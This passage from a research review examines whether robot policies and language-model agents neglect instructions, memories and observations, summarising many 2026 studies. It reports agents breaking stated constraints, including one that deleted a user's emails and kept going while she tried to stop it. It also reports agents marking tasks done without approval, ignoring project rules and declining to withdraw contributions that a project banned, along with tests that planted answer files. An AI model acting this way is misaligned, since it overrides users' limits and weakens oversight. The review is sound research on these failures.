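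The encoded goal can therefore control the robot. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate part for producing actions. The edit also has to be in a form the rest of the network can use, so a failure to restore the goal wouldn't prove that the model never uses it.

Their best-known experiment changes the action-producing part instead. The researchers recorded its activity during one task and copied it into the last two of π0.5's 18 action layers while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The robot's movements matched the recorded task more closely than the requested one 99.6 per cent of the time. The rate was also high for X-VLA (99.8 per cent) and OpenVLA-OFT (96.4), but much lower for GR00T N1.5 (57.0) and SmolVLA (52.1). These rates exclude steps where the movement resembled both tasks about equally, which made up 60 per cent of X-VLA's steps.

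On a real arm, the researchers also moved the object from the recorded task 10 to 15 cm away from its old position. With the copied activity in place, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. They infer that the late layers represent a movement to particular coordinates rather than a goal such as "pick up the block", and that this explains why robot policies fail when someone moves an object slightly.

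The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from this experiment. Overwriting the last layers with recorded activity is close to replaying recorded commands, so the arm had little chance to respond to the scene. Without the copied activity, the same arm went to the object's new position, so the policy could use the object's position. The researchers had overridden the layers in which it did so.

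### How the models differ

Grant and colleagues also measured how well each policy does with an empty instruction.

| Policy | Object: correct instruction | Object: empty | Goal: correct instruction | Goal: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
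| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

Every policy with results for the Goal suite needed the instruction there. On the Object suite, removing it lowered one policy's success rate by 4 points and another's by 89. Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene leaves the task unclear. This fits OpenVLA-OFT well but not SmolVLA, which failed every time without the instruction even though the scene made the task clear. A different version of SmolVLA, trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, had an 82 per cent success rate on easy tasks with an empty prompt, compared with 85 per cent with the instruction. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model depends on a redundant instruction.

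"Unclear" also has to mean unclear given the training data, not to a person looking at the table. With this reading, the policies that returned to the tomato sauce fit the rule.

The studies agree that the instruction is present inside these models and that vision strongly influences their movements. They disagree about how much of that influence actually comes from the instruction, carried through the visual pathway. Shi and colleagues' results on the Goal suite show that much of it can, at least in π0.5. But even a policy that depends on its instruction may not understand it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

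### Finding neglect from the inside

In most of these studies, researchers first saw the problem in the agent's behaviour. Mini and colleagues chose the maze agent because they knew it sometimes ignored the cheese. Jiang and colleagues swapped the instructions before they examined the networks. In the driving study by Cercola and colleagues, the model's plans had already shown that it braked too little before a probe showed that it had encoded the obstacle. Internal methods mainly helped explain where a known failure arose.

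The progress probe came closer to giving an early warning. Its estimates didn't change with the noun, and the researchers could see this from recorded images without running the robot. But a different probe on the same model responded to the noun, so the progress probe's results didn't prove that the policy ignored it. The researchers still needed the ten episodes with a swapped fruit to show that.

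If a policy is simple enough to read, people can see directly which inputs it ignores. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. One of its tests was DistShift, a small grid world where an agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

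The tree solved the task consistently. It checked what was in particular squares near the agent, and the researchers could see from these checks that the agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and not to step into lava. The wall happened to lead to the goal, but the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal or to find a way around lava.

The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. Neural networks trained on the same task failed in the same way, but no one could have seen this from their ordinary scores. A new tree trained with the goal and lava in random places learned to identify the goal and walk into it. Marton (2026) uses the same case in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* to argue for policies that people can inspect.

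This is the clearest example here of an internal examination that found neglect before a behavioural test did. It was easier because DistShift's designers had built it to expose this kind of error, and the researchers knew to check whether the tree tested for the goal. Still, they could read in the tree that the proxy was following the wall, instead of having to guess.

Few policies are this easy to read. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes across a set of standard control tasks, and on some tasks they did much worse than a neural network. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the tree's average reward was −57 and the network's was 241. Another option is to train a network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may behave differently from the network. The better of two such trees scored −150 in LunarLander. Someone inspecting that tree could conclude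 that the network ignores an input it actually uses, or fail to notice one it ignores.

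## Experiments on language-model agents: memory, observations and instructions

Language-model agents are too large to read like a small decision tree, but their inputs are easy to edit. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's requests, the tool results and any stored notes all reach the model as text in one context, so a tester can delete or replace a note without retraining the model.

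The shared context also makes results harder to interpret, because the same information often appears in several places. If an agent has repeated a user's rule in its own messages, deleting the original leaves the copies. Knowledge from pretraining can also replace any of the model's inputs, and a tester can't remove that knowledge. Even if nothing else in the context repeats the advice to check search results carefully, it may change nothing because the model would have checked them anyway.

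### Records of past tasks

Some agents improve by keeping records of earlier tasks while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents depend on these records. *Raw experience* is a transcript of an earlier successful attempt. *Condensed experience* is a short list of lessons a model has drawn from such attempts, such as looking up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous.

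The researchers used four existing memory systems. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give both kinds of experience to a single agent, G-Memory gives both to a team of agents, and ReasoningBank gives only the lessons. The paper's description of the setup lists 13 models, which matches the number in the abstract, but it gives the total as 10. Six are closed models, the newest being GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and seven are versions of the open-weight Qwen3. The researchers report results for each model with only one or two of the memory systems.

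| Change | Transcripts | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Heading kept, content removed | Heading kept, content removed |
| Shuffle | Steps in random order | Not used |
| Irrelevant | Transcripts of unrelated tasks | Generalities, such as a remark that art expresses emotion |
| Corrupt | Not used | Some words replaced by error codes |
| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols |

Changing the transcripts sharply lowered success on most tasks, while changing the lessons usually made little difference. In ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks, a team of Qwen3-235B agents succeeded 78.4 per cent of the time. Replacing one set of transcripts with irrelevant ones reduced this to 47.8 per cent. Replacing the lessons with symbols instead gave 77.6 per cent, one fewer success than with the original lessons.

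In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, emptying the transcripts was about as harmful as replacing them with irrelevant ones. The agents therefore seem to have done worse because they lost information they had been using, not because the irrelevant transcripts misled them the way an unrelated sentence disrupts a robot.

### When nonsense works as well as advice

The agents might have overlooked the lessons because the transcripts were more informative. ReasoningBank supplies lessons without transcripts, so it provides a test of this explanation. Zhao and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Deleting the lessons lowered success on all four groups of tasks. Corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols had almost no effect, and sometimes raised success slightly. Two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly insensitive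 to these changes.

If the researchers had only deleted the lessons, they would have concluded that the agent was using them. The nonsense version shows that the benefit came from having such a section in the prompt, regardless of its content. In the paper's example of this version, the nonsense symbols still follow a line telling the agent that it has gathered experience on a similar task and should use it. That line might make the agent more persistent, or any extra text might change how the agent behaves. Testing a neutral paragraph of the same length that doesn't mention experience would help separate these explanations.

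The content of the lessons may still matter in some tasks, because an average success rate can hide effects that cancel out. Zhao and colleagues also collected tasks in which an agent succeeded without the lessons and failed with them. In one, a user wanted to know the refund for a cancelled order. One stored lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was visible. The agent cited this lesson, skipped the details and reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the details and gave the accepted answer of $365.42.

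The lesson had influenced that agent, but for the worse. If helpful and harmful lessons are about equally common, replacing them all with symbols will leave the average unchanged. Swapping one valid lesson for another that calls for a different action would avoid this problem, but none of the five changes does this.

Sometimes even changing the transcripts made little difference. With ExpeL, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 62 of 100 questions that required combining several facts, and between 63 and 65 after each of the seven changes to its transcripts or lessons. The researchers attribute this to the model's knowledge from pretraining, which leaves little for past experience to add.

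### Facts that pretraining can't supply

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, ruled out that kind of substitute by inventing the facts the agent had to remember. In one session, for example, a customer and the agent agree on a refund amount that appears nowhere else, and in a later session the agent has to pay it. Without memory, gpt-4.1-mini never succeeded at a task that depended on an earlier session.

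When its memory was a summary written by a language model, gpt-4.1-mini succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of the hardest tasks, depending on the domain. It could only have done this by using the summary's content, so agents don't disregard summaries in general. The results probably differ from ReasoningBank's because these summaries contained specific facts the model couldn't guess, while general advice often repeats what a capable model already does.

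Mishra and Mishra also calculated an *ignore rate*. Of the cases in which the memory returned every fact the agent needed, this is the share in which the agent's tool calls omitted at least one. In the hardest tasks, a fact changed between sessions and the agent needed the latest version. One type of memory searched old conversations for passages similar to the current request. It returned the latest value in 55 cases, and gpt-4.1-mini failed to act on that value in 25 of them, an ignore rate of 0.45. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.6.

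"Ignore" is also too strong a word for many of these failures. The search returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer, so an agent that paid the old amount had relied on its memory but chosen the wrong record. The automatic check missed some values that the agent had used in a different format, so the true failure rate is probably somewhat lower.

The researchers ran smaller checks on newer models, using only the customer-support tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75 per cent of the time with the search-based memory and 100 per cent with memories that replaced old values. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75 per cent of the time even with full transcripts of the earlier sessions. It quoted the agreed amounts but declined to pay them without a supervisor's approval, noting that they rested on the user's own claims. This was a decision about whether to trust the memory,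 but it lowers the success rate just as neglecting the memory would.

### Solutions left in plain view

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks, where agents would come across them unexpectedly rather than in a memory system where they expect to find help. In Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and SWE-Bench, which tests software repairs, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which tests everyday tasks such as managing email, it was a command whose documentation said that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

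The table gives the share of runs in which the solution's name or description appeared in the agent's context, then the share in which the agent opened, ran or otherwise referred to the solution in a command. The version of Command A Reasoning in the table had extra training on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2%, 37.1% | 78.6%, 49.9% | 79.7%, 50.3% |
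| SWE-Bench | 98.2%, 17.4% | 53.4%, 5.9% | 93.9%, 14.8% |
| AppWorld | 97.5%, 0.5% | 100.0%, 0.3% | 90.8%, 6.3% |

These shares are out of all runs. In the Terminal-Bench runs where the agent found the solution, gpt-oss-120b used it 46 per cent of the time and the other two models about 63 per cent. Engländer and colleagues write that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. This is true of all three models on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but only of gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench.

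The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate all the files they discovered, so a run that left the solution unopened also disregarded an instruction. The instruction had some effect, since gpt-oss-120b used the solution less often with the basic prompt, in only 23.1 per cent of runs.

The agents might not have used the solution because they suspected a trap. To check, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read each agent's reasoning over the three turns after it saw the solution. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the command in 78.3 per cent of the runs in which it saw the command but didn't use it. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because written reasoning can omit things that affected a decision.

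Inability is a less likely explanation for the model's failure to use the file. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, it did so in 95 per cent of runs, and its success rate rose from 55.9 to 81.7 per cent. A message sent when the model first came across the file, asking it to reflect on what it had seen, raised use of the file from 37.1 to 53.3 per cent.

A planted solution isn't quite an intended input, though. Developers don't normally expect an agent to copy an answer it happens to find, and many would call that cheating. The experiment mainly shows whether an unexpected observation changes an agent's plan, and is weaker evidence about whether agents disregard observations their designers meant them to use.

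The gap also depended on the agent's reasoning, tools and training. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the Terminal-Bench solution from 11.1 to 37.1 per cent. Adding a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench lowered use from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent, although the agent solved more tasks. On AppWorld, a version of Command A trained on AppWorld's own tasks used the solution in 3.7 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the version trained on a broader set.

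Engländer and colleagues suggest that in expert demonstrations the tool results always fit the expert's plan, so a model gets no practice in changing course after a surprise. This resembles the robot datasets in which the scene always matches the instruction. They tried three ways of training models to react to surprises, but none made the models use the solutions more. They tested only open-weight models, so their results don't show how the leading closed models would behave.

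### Checklists and traces that a model wrote itself

Designers may also intend a model to rely on its own notes. Some systems have a model fill in a checklist or rubric before it decides, so that a person can change the decision by correcting an entry. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested whether such corrections work on 12 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with Qwen 3's extended reasoning turned off.

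In each task, a fixed rule turns the notes into the answer. A chemistry grade, for example, is the sum of the points for the rubric items marked as true. The researchers first checked whether the model's answer followed from its own notes. They then changed the notes, gave them back to the model with the original question, and checked whether the new answer followed from the changed notes.

| Model and task | Answer fits its own notes | Answer fits both before and after the change |
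|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, grading chemistry | 70% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B, grading chemistry | 83% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, predicting a program's output | 60% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B, predicting a program's output | 74% | 16% |

Agreement between the notes and the answer before the change is therefore poor evidence that the notes determined the answer. The largest drop came when Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, had to predict a short program's output. Its notes listed the value of each variable step by step, but it could also see the program. A model that is good at code can work out the output directly from the program, so it doesn't need the notes.

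Disregarding a false step may be sensible, because the standard prompt didn't say that the notes took priority over the program. Telling models to trust the notes had mixed results. With the strongest wording, Qwen3 8B's score on the stricter test rose from 52 to 63 per cent in grading but fell from 31 to 21 per cent in fact-checking.

The problem largely disappeared when the model only had to pass its notes to a program that calculated the answer. In most cases, the gap between the two measures fell below 3 percentage points. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from difficulty applying the rule. That is plausible for grading, but in the code task the tool also prevented the model from working out its own answer, so the improvement there doesn't show that the model had been trying to use its notes.

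### Lost constraints and neglected ones

An agent can break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context, as in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, or because the rule is there but has too little influence. A larger experiment in the same study helps distinguish these causes. The researchers put one constraint, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them, at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens (the word-sized units in which a model reads text). They then made a request that could lead the model to break the constraint.

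The first column of results covers six constraints, tested by having the model write a free response or call a tool. The other columns cover 15 constraints, tested by having the model choose between two answers.

| What the model received | gpt-oss-120b, free response | gpt-oss-120b, two choices | Qwen3-30B, two choices | Gemma-4-E4B, two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no constraint | 27.8% | 46.1% | 44.5% | 37.9% |
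| Full history, constraint at the start | 73.4% | 65.1% | 45.7% | 39.3% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% | 58.5% | 59.8% | 45.8% |
| Summary, then the constraint | 99.7% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

In free responses, gpt-oss-120b complied with the user's constraint 31.8 per cent of the time after compaction, little more than if the user had never stated it. When the researchers put the constraint back, compliance rose to 99.7 per cent. Most of the failures after compaction therefore happened because the constraint had been lost from the context.

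The second row shows neglect. The constraint was still in the context, yet gpt-oss-120b broke it in about a quarter of its free responses. For Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-E4B, adding the constraint to the full history raised compliance by only about one percentage point. Both models followed the constraint almost perfectly when it came at the end of a short summary, so they were capable of following it. The constraint's position and the length of the context both differed, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the neglect.

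How often a constraint survives compaction depends on the model writing the summary, its prompt and the kind of conversation. The newer GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent of constraints. To reduce these losses, the researchers used a separate small model that collects constraints from the user's messages and adds them after the summary. This raised compliance in the two-choice test to between 93.4 and 96.3 per cent.

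They also studied 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests. One compression method kept only 0.8 per cent of these, yet the model chose the compliant answer 80.2 per cent of the time. Many of the constraints probably required something the model would have done anyway, though other parts of the compressed history may also have helped.

### When an agent's history outweighs its instructions

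Besides burying an instruction, a long history can contain many examples of the agent doing something else. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents managing a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to reduce emissions. *Goal drift* was 0 when all the fund's money was in stocks that served the assigned goal and 1 when it was all in stocks that served the other goal.

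The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal over 30 steps. Newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift under the same pressure. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

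The system prompt hadn't changed, so the earlier actions in the context must have caused the difference. This resembles the copycat problem in imitation learning, with the past actions as a proxy for the goal.

In another experiment, the researchers applied a substitution test to the system prompt. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched in most runs when it reasoned before acting.

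Some of the measured drift had other causes. GPT-5-mini fell short of the assigned goal until a clearer prompt specified that its budget included the stocks it already held, which suggests a misunderstanding. Other models responded to the goal incompletely, buying the right stocks with new money but failing to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

In one test, the system prompt asked for profit and the next user message asked for lower emissions, so the agent could not obey both. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Obedience to the system prompt was a poor predictor of drift, since Qwen3-235B came closest to the two GPT models on this test but drifted easily in others.

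Each of these results comes from about ten runs. In a second simulation, where agents put emergency-room patients in order, most models recovered much better from an inherited history. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from late 2025, so the study can't show whether later models still inherit drift.

### Rules that fade or pile up

An instruction may also lose influence without any opposing pressure. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested this with a system prompt that told Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small and now old model, to answer only in French. The user wrote in English for eight turns, and 78 per cent of the conversations stayed in French throughout. Increasing the model's attention to the system prompt raised this to between 84 and 91 per cent, but with 32 conversations in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

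The result was clearer in a test of single long responses from the even smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the extra attention to the instruction raised the share written entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent. The instruction had therefore been available to the model but had too little weight. In forced-length responses from the 1.5B model, more weight also raised the share that drifted into discussing the instruction itself, from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent.

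*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests whether ordinary social pressure in a long conversation leads a model to break a constraint that it still remembers. Asking the model to repeat its instructions wouldn't reveal this kind of failure, so the paper treats remembering a constraint and obeying it as separate questions.

The number of instructions also affects whether models follow them all. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as a required first word, a ban on exclamation marks, and lists of words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed all of them, whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message.

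This measure is very strict. A model that followed each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, of its responses. A model can therefore score zero while following most of its rules. The measure also doesn't show which rules influenced the model. Many essays contain no exclamation marks anyway, so a tester would need to know how often the model uses them without the rule.

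## Records of agents in use

In most experiments on language-model agents, researchers write the rules and choose the tasks. Records of agents at work contain rules that people wrote for their own projects, and breaking them has real consequences. But a record shows only what happened. If an agent added tests after a developer asked for them, the record doesn't show whether the agent would have added them anyway.

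### Turning written rules into checks

Many developers keep standing instructions for coding agents in a *context file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared these files with the agents' finished work. They collected 621 distinct versions of context files and linked each one to the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while it was in force. The data cover 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 public repositories.

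A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the snapshots. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action and left evidence in the files. "Run the linter", for example, fails the last condition because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran this style-checking tool. One of the researchers reviewed 84 snapshots by hand and found that the model identified instructions reliably. It was less reliable at judging whether an instruction left evidence (85 per cent correct), and usually erred by keeping too many.

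For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair followed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script agreed with it on at least 60 per cent of the pairs it got right. They obtained scripts for 4,123 instructions and ran each script only on commits that touched the type of file it concerned. About half of the scripts had no such commit, which left 2,053 instructions and 18,594 checks.

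### Always or never

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 per cent of the commits it applied to.

| Group | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the software | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |
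| All instructions to Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% |
| All instructions to Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% |
| All instructions to Codex | 117 | 51.2% |

Two of these differences remained significant when the researchers dropped instructions that applied to few commits. Agents followed implementation instructions more often than testing instructions, and Copilot complied more often than Claude Code. Both differences were small, and the second may be due to the two agents receiving different kinds of instructions.

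Few individual instructions had compliance rates close to the average. Agents followed 54.4 per cent of instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3 per cent in none, and 8.3 per cent in only some. This is partly because about a quarter of the instructions had only one applicable commit, so they could score only 0 or 100 per cent. But 86.2 per cent of instructions with at least five applicable commits still scored 0 or 100 per cent.

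Occasional lapses can't explain that figure. If an agent had an independent 60 per cent chance of following a rule in each of five commits, it would follow the rule in all five or in none only about 9 per cent of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Something that stays the same from commit to commit must largely determine whether the agent follows the rule. It could be how the agent treats the rule, or it could be something else.

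A rule may not have applied to the commit it was checked against, because Voria and colleagues matched rules to commits by file type. A rule about database code could count as applicable to any Python file. The researchers argue that such mismatches can only inflate compliance, because many scripts pass a commit unless they find a violation. In their check, 62.3 per cent of the scripts passed a commit that touched no relevant files. The rest did not, so a mismatch could also lower measured compliance.

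Faulty scripts may explain some of the instructions that agents apparently never followed. In a manual review, only 67 of 94 accepted scripts correctly implemented their instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script with this error could fail every commit even if the agent followed the actual rule. If 29 per cent of the 2,053 scripts were wrong and every wrong script reported only violations, they would account for about 590 of the 766 instructions apparently never followed. The true number is probably much lower, since some errors make a script too lenient. The scripts also read whole files instead of just the agent's changes, so an old violation could count against every later commit that touched the same file.

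An agent may comply with an instruction without relying on it. If all the function names in a project already follow the same style, an agent that imitates the surrounding code will comply with a naming rule it never read. The rule is then redundant, so even perfect compliance is no evidence that it influenced the agent.

Finally, the commits don't show whether a person affected the result. The researchers kept only commits with strong signs of agent authorship, such as a dedicated bot account, but a developer could still have edited the work before committing it or told the agent during the session to ignore a rule.

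These problems weaken some findings more than others. If a rule applied, the script was correct and the agent never complied, then the rule failed to produce the required behaviour, whatever the agent would have done without it. If the agent always complied, a comparison without the rule is needed to tell whether the rule made a difference.

### The missing comparison

Suppose an agent follows a rule in 80 per cent of commits. The table shows two possible rates of compliance without the rule. The last column assumes that the rule never causes a violation.

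| Compliance without the rule | Compliance with the rule | Effect of the rule | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 80% | 2 points | 2 of every 22 (9%) |
| 20% | 80% | 60 points | 60 of every 80 (75%) |

The agent nearly disregards the rule in the first case and relies on it heavily in the second. The records would look the same in both cases, and collecting more wouldn't distinguish them, because the rule was in force throughout. Even an experiment would need about 3,300 runs with the rule and 3,300 without it for the two-point difference to reach two standard errors.

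### Coding agents with and without the rule

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, nearly provide the missing comparison. They gave four coding agents 106 real issues from 49 repositories with rules about AI contributions. In the unaided condition, the rule was usually in a file the agent had to find and open. Agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs, so this condition is nearly the same as having no rule. In another condition, the researchers quoted the rule in AGENTS.md.

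| Rule | Model | Complied unaided | Complied with the rule quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% |
| Run the required checks | GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 8% |
| Disclose the use of AI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 77% |
| Don't submit AI contributions | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 10% |

GPT-5.5 ran the checks just as often without the rule, so its 92 per cent compliance is not evidence that it was following the rule. Quoting the disclosure rule made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each figure comes from only 25 to 30 runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

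GPT-5.3-Codex provides the strongest evidence of neglect. It ran the required checks in only 2 of 26 runs, even though the rule was in its context. It was able to comply, since it ran the checks in all 27 cases where a message after an unaided run named the rule it had broken. Yang and colleagues write that reminders and quotations restore compliance with rules about both disclosure and checks, but in their results only this direct feedback restored compliance with rules about checks.

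Violations of bans on AI contributions are harder to interpret. Agents were asked to fix an issue in a repository with such a ban, so those that went ahead may have put the user's request above the ban. When a message pointed out the ban and asked for the contribution to be withdrawn, GPT-5.5 withdrew it in none of 30 cases, and the other three agents did so in 13 of 87.

Other comparisons also suggest that agents often comply with a project's norms without being given them. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026), supplying the norms to three models on 121 tasks raised compliance by 7 to 11 per cent of its original level. The compliance rate without the norms was therefore at least nine tenths of the rate with them.

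Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found much larger effects for instructions about which tools to use. Agents used uv, a program for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Some of this gap may come from differences between projects, since a project whose context file mentions uv probably contains other signs of it. But when the researchers ran the same tasks with the context files removed, agents used these tools less. This is good evidence that agents don't entirely disregard context files.

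The same experiment shows why task success is a poor measure of whether an agent uses its context file. Files written by developers changed what agents did and raised costs by up to 19 per cent, but improved task success by only 2.4 points on average, a gain that could be due to chance.

Another way to get a baseline is to choose a rule that no agent would follow by accident. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added such a rule to the context files for 86 coding tasks. It told agents to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function they added or changed. Agents would practically never do this without the rule, so nearly all compliance can be credited to the instruction.

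With direct wording, Claude Opus 5 added the required comment to every relevant function in 78.0 per cent of sessions, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 71.6 per cent. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, did so in 6.7 and 1.3 per cent, but they ran in different software from the Claude models, which may explain part of the difference. When the researchers instead phrased the rule as a prohibition on changing a function without adding the comment, Claude Sonnet 5's compliance fell to 17.3 per cent.

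### One deployed agent under two prompts

If developers changed an agent's instructions partway through its use, the records can be used to compare its behavior before and after the change. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 messages from a trial in which a GPT-4o agent helped people think about their careers. The organizers rewrote the system prompt between the trial's two rounds.

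| Behaviour | First prompt | Agent's messages | Second prompt | Agent's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two sentences | Be concise | 24% | Write one or two sentences | 72% |
| Praise or reassurance | Don't overdo it | 84% | Don't be overly agreeable | 52% |
| Challenging the user | Not mentioned | 1.1% | Challenge gently | 1.2% |

The request for gentle challenges had almost no visible effect. Human coders often disagreed about which messages counted as challenges, but they agreed that challenges were rare. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed none of its rules about manner, but this conclusion may be too strong for praise. The agent praised people in half of its messages, so it seems to have disregarded the instruction not to be overly agreeable, but it had praised them far more often under the milder instruction.

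The comparison isn't controlled, because the participants changed along with the prompt. They were students in the first round and a national sample in the second, which may explain some of the differences.

The study also covers rules that someone can check only by reading the conversation, such as a rule that the agent be gently challenging. Coding benchmarks tend to leave such rules out. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), for instance, describes a benchmark that admits a rule only if an agent's work leaves an artifact that a checker can open.

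### What developers complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The most common type of problem, found in 38.3 per cent of these episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, and others marked tasks as done without the required approval.

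This figure isn't a violation rate, because the researchers didn't count the constraints that agents obeyed and couldn't see violations that developers missed or quietly fixed. The share of episodes involving a broken constraint rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell, so the rising share doesn't show that agents broke constraints more often.

Tang and colleagues attributed 36.5 per cent of all episodes to an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.3 per cent to lost context. The first category also includes cases that fitted no more specific cause. Some of its cases may really be lost context, because a conversation log can show that a developer gave an instruction but not whether it was still in the model's context later.

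### A deleted inbox

Public incidents pose the same problem. Summer Yue described one first-hand in posts about her inbox that Willison reproduced. TechBriefly (2026) reported that OpenClaw deleted more than 200 of her emails, although it had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), describes the agent as ignoring her commands, but compaction had already removed her original instruction from its context.

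The incident shows that weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox didn't guarantee safe behaviour on a large one. It can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the users who gave OpenClaw similar instructions without trouble. Yue also sent messages from her phone while the agent was deleting emails, but they didn't stop it and she had to run to her computer. Those messages are a better candidate for input the agent disregarded, though the software may not have passed them to the model in time.

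## Finding neglect before release

Records of agents in use reveal neglect only after it has had consequences, but testers can look for it earlier by applying the methods above in a fixed order. They first list the intended inputs and check which of these can be predicted from the other inputs. They then build distinguishing cases and swap one valid input for another. If the agent's behaviour is ambiguous, they examine the network's internals. After any retraining, they test again on new cases.

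A hypothetical warehouse robot shows how the steps fit together. It carries crates from a conveyor to one of four loading bays, a task it learned from 20,000 recordings of people operating it by remote control.

### Listing the inputs and what predicts them

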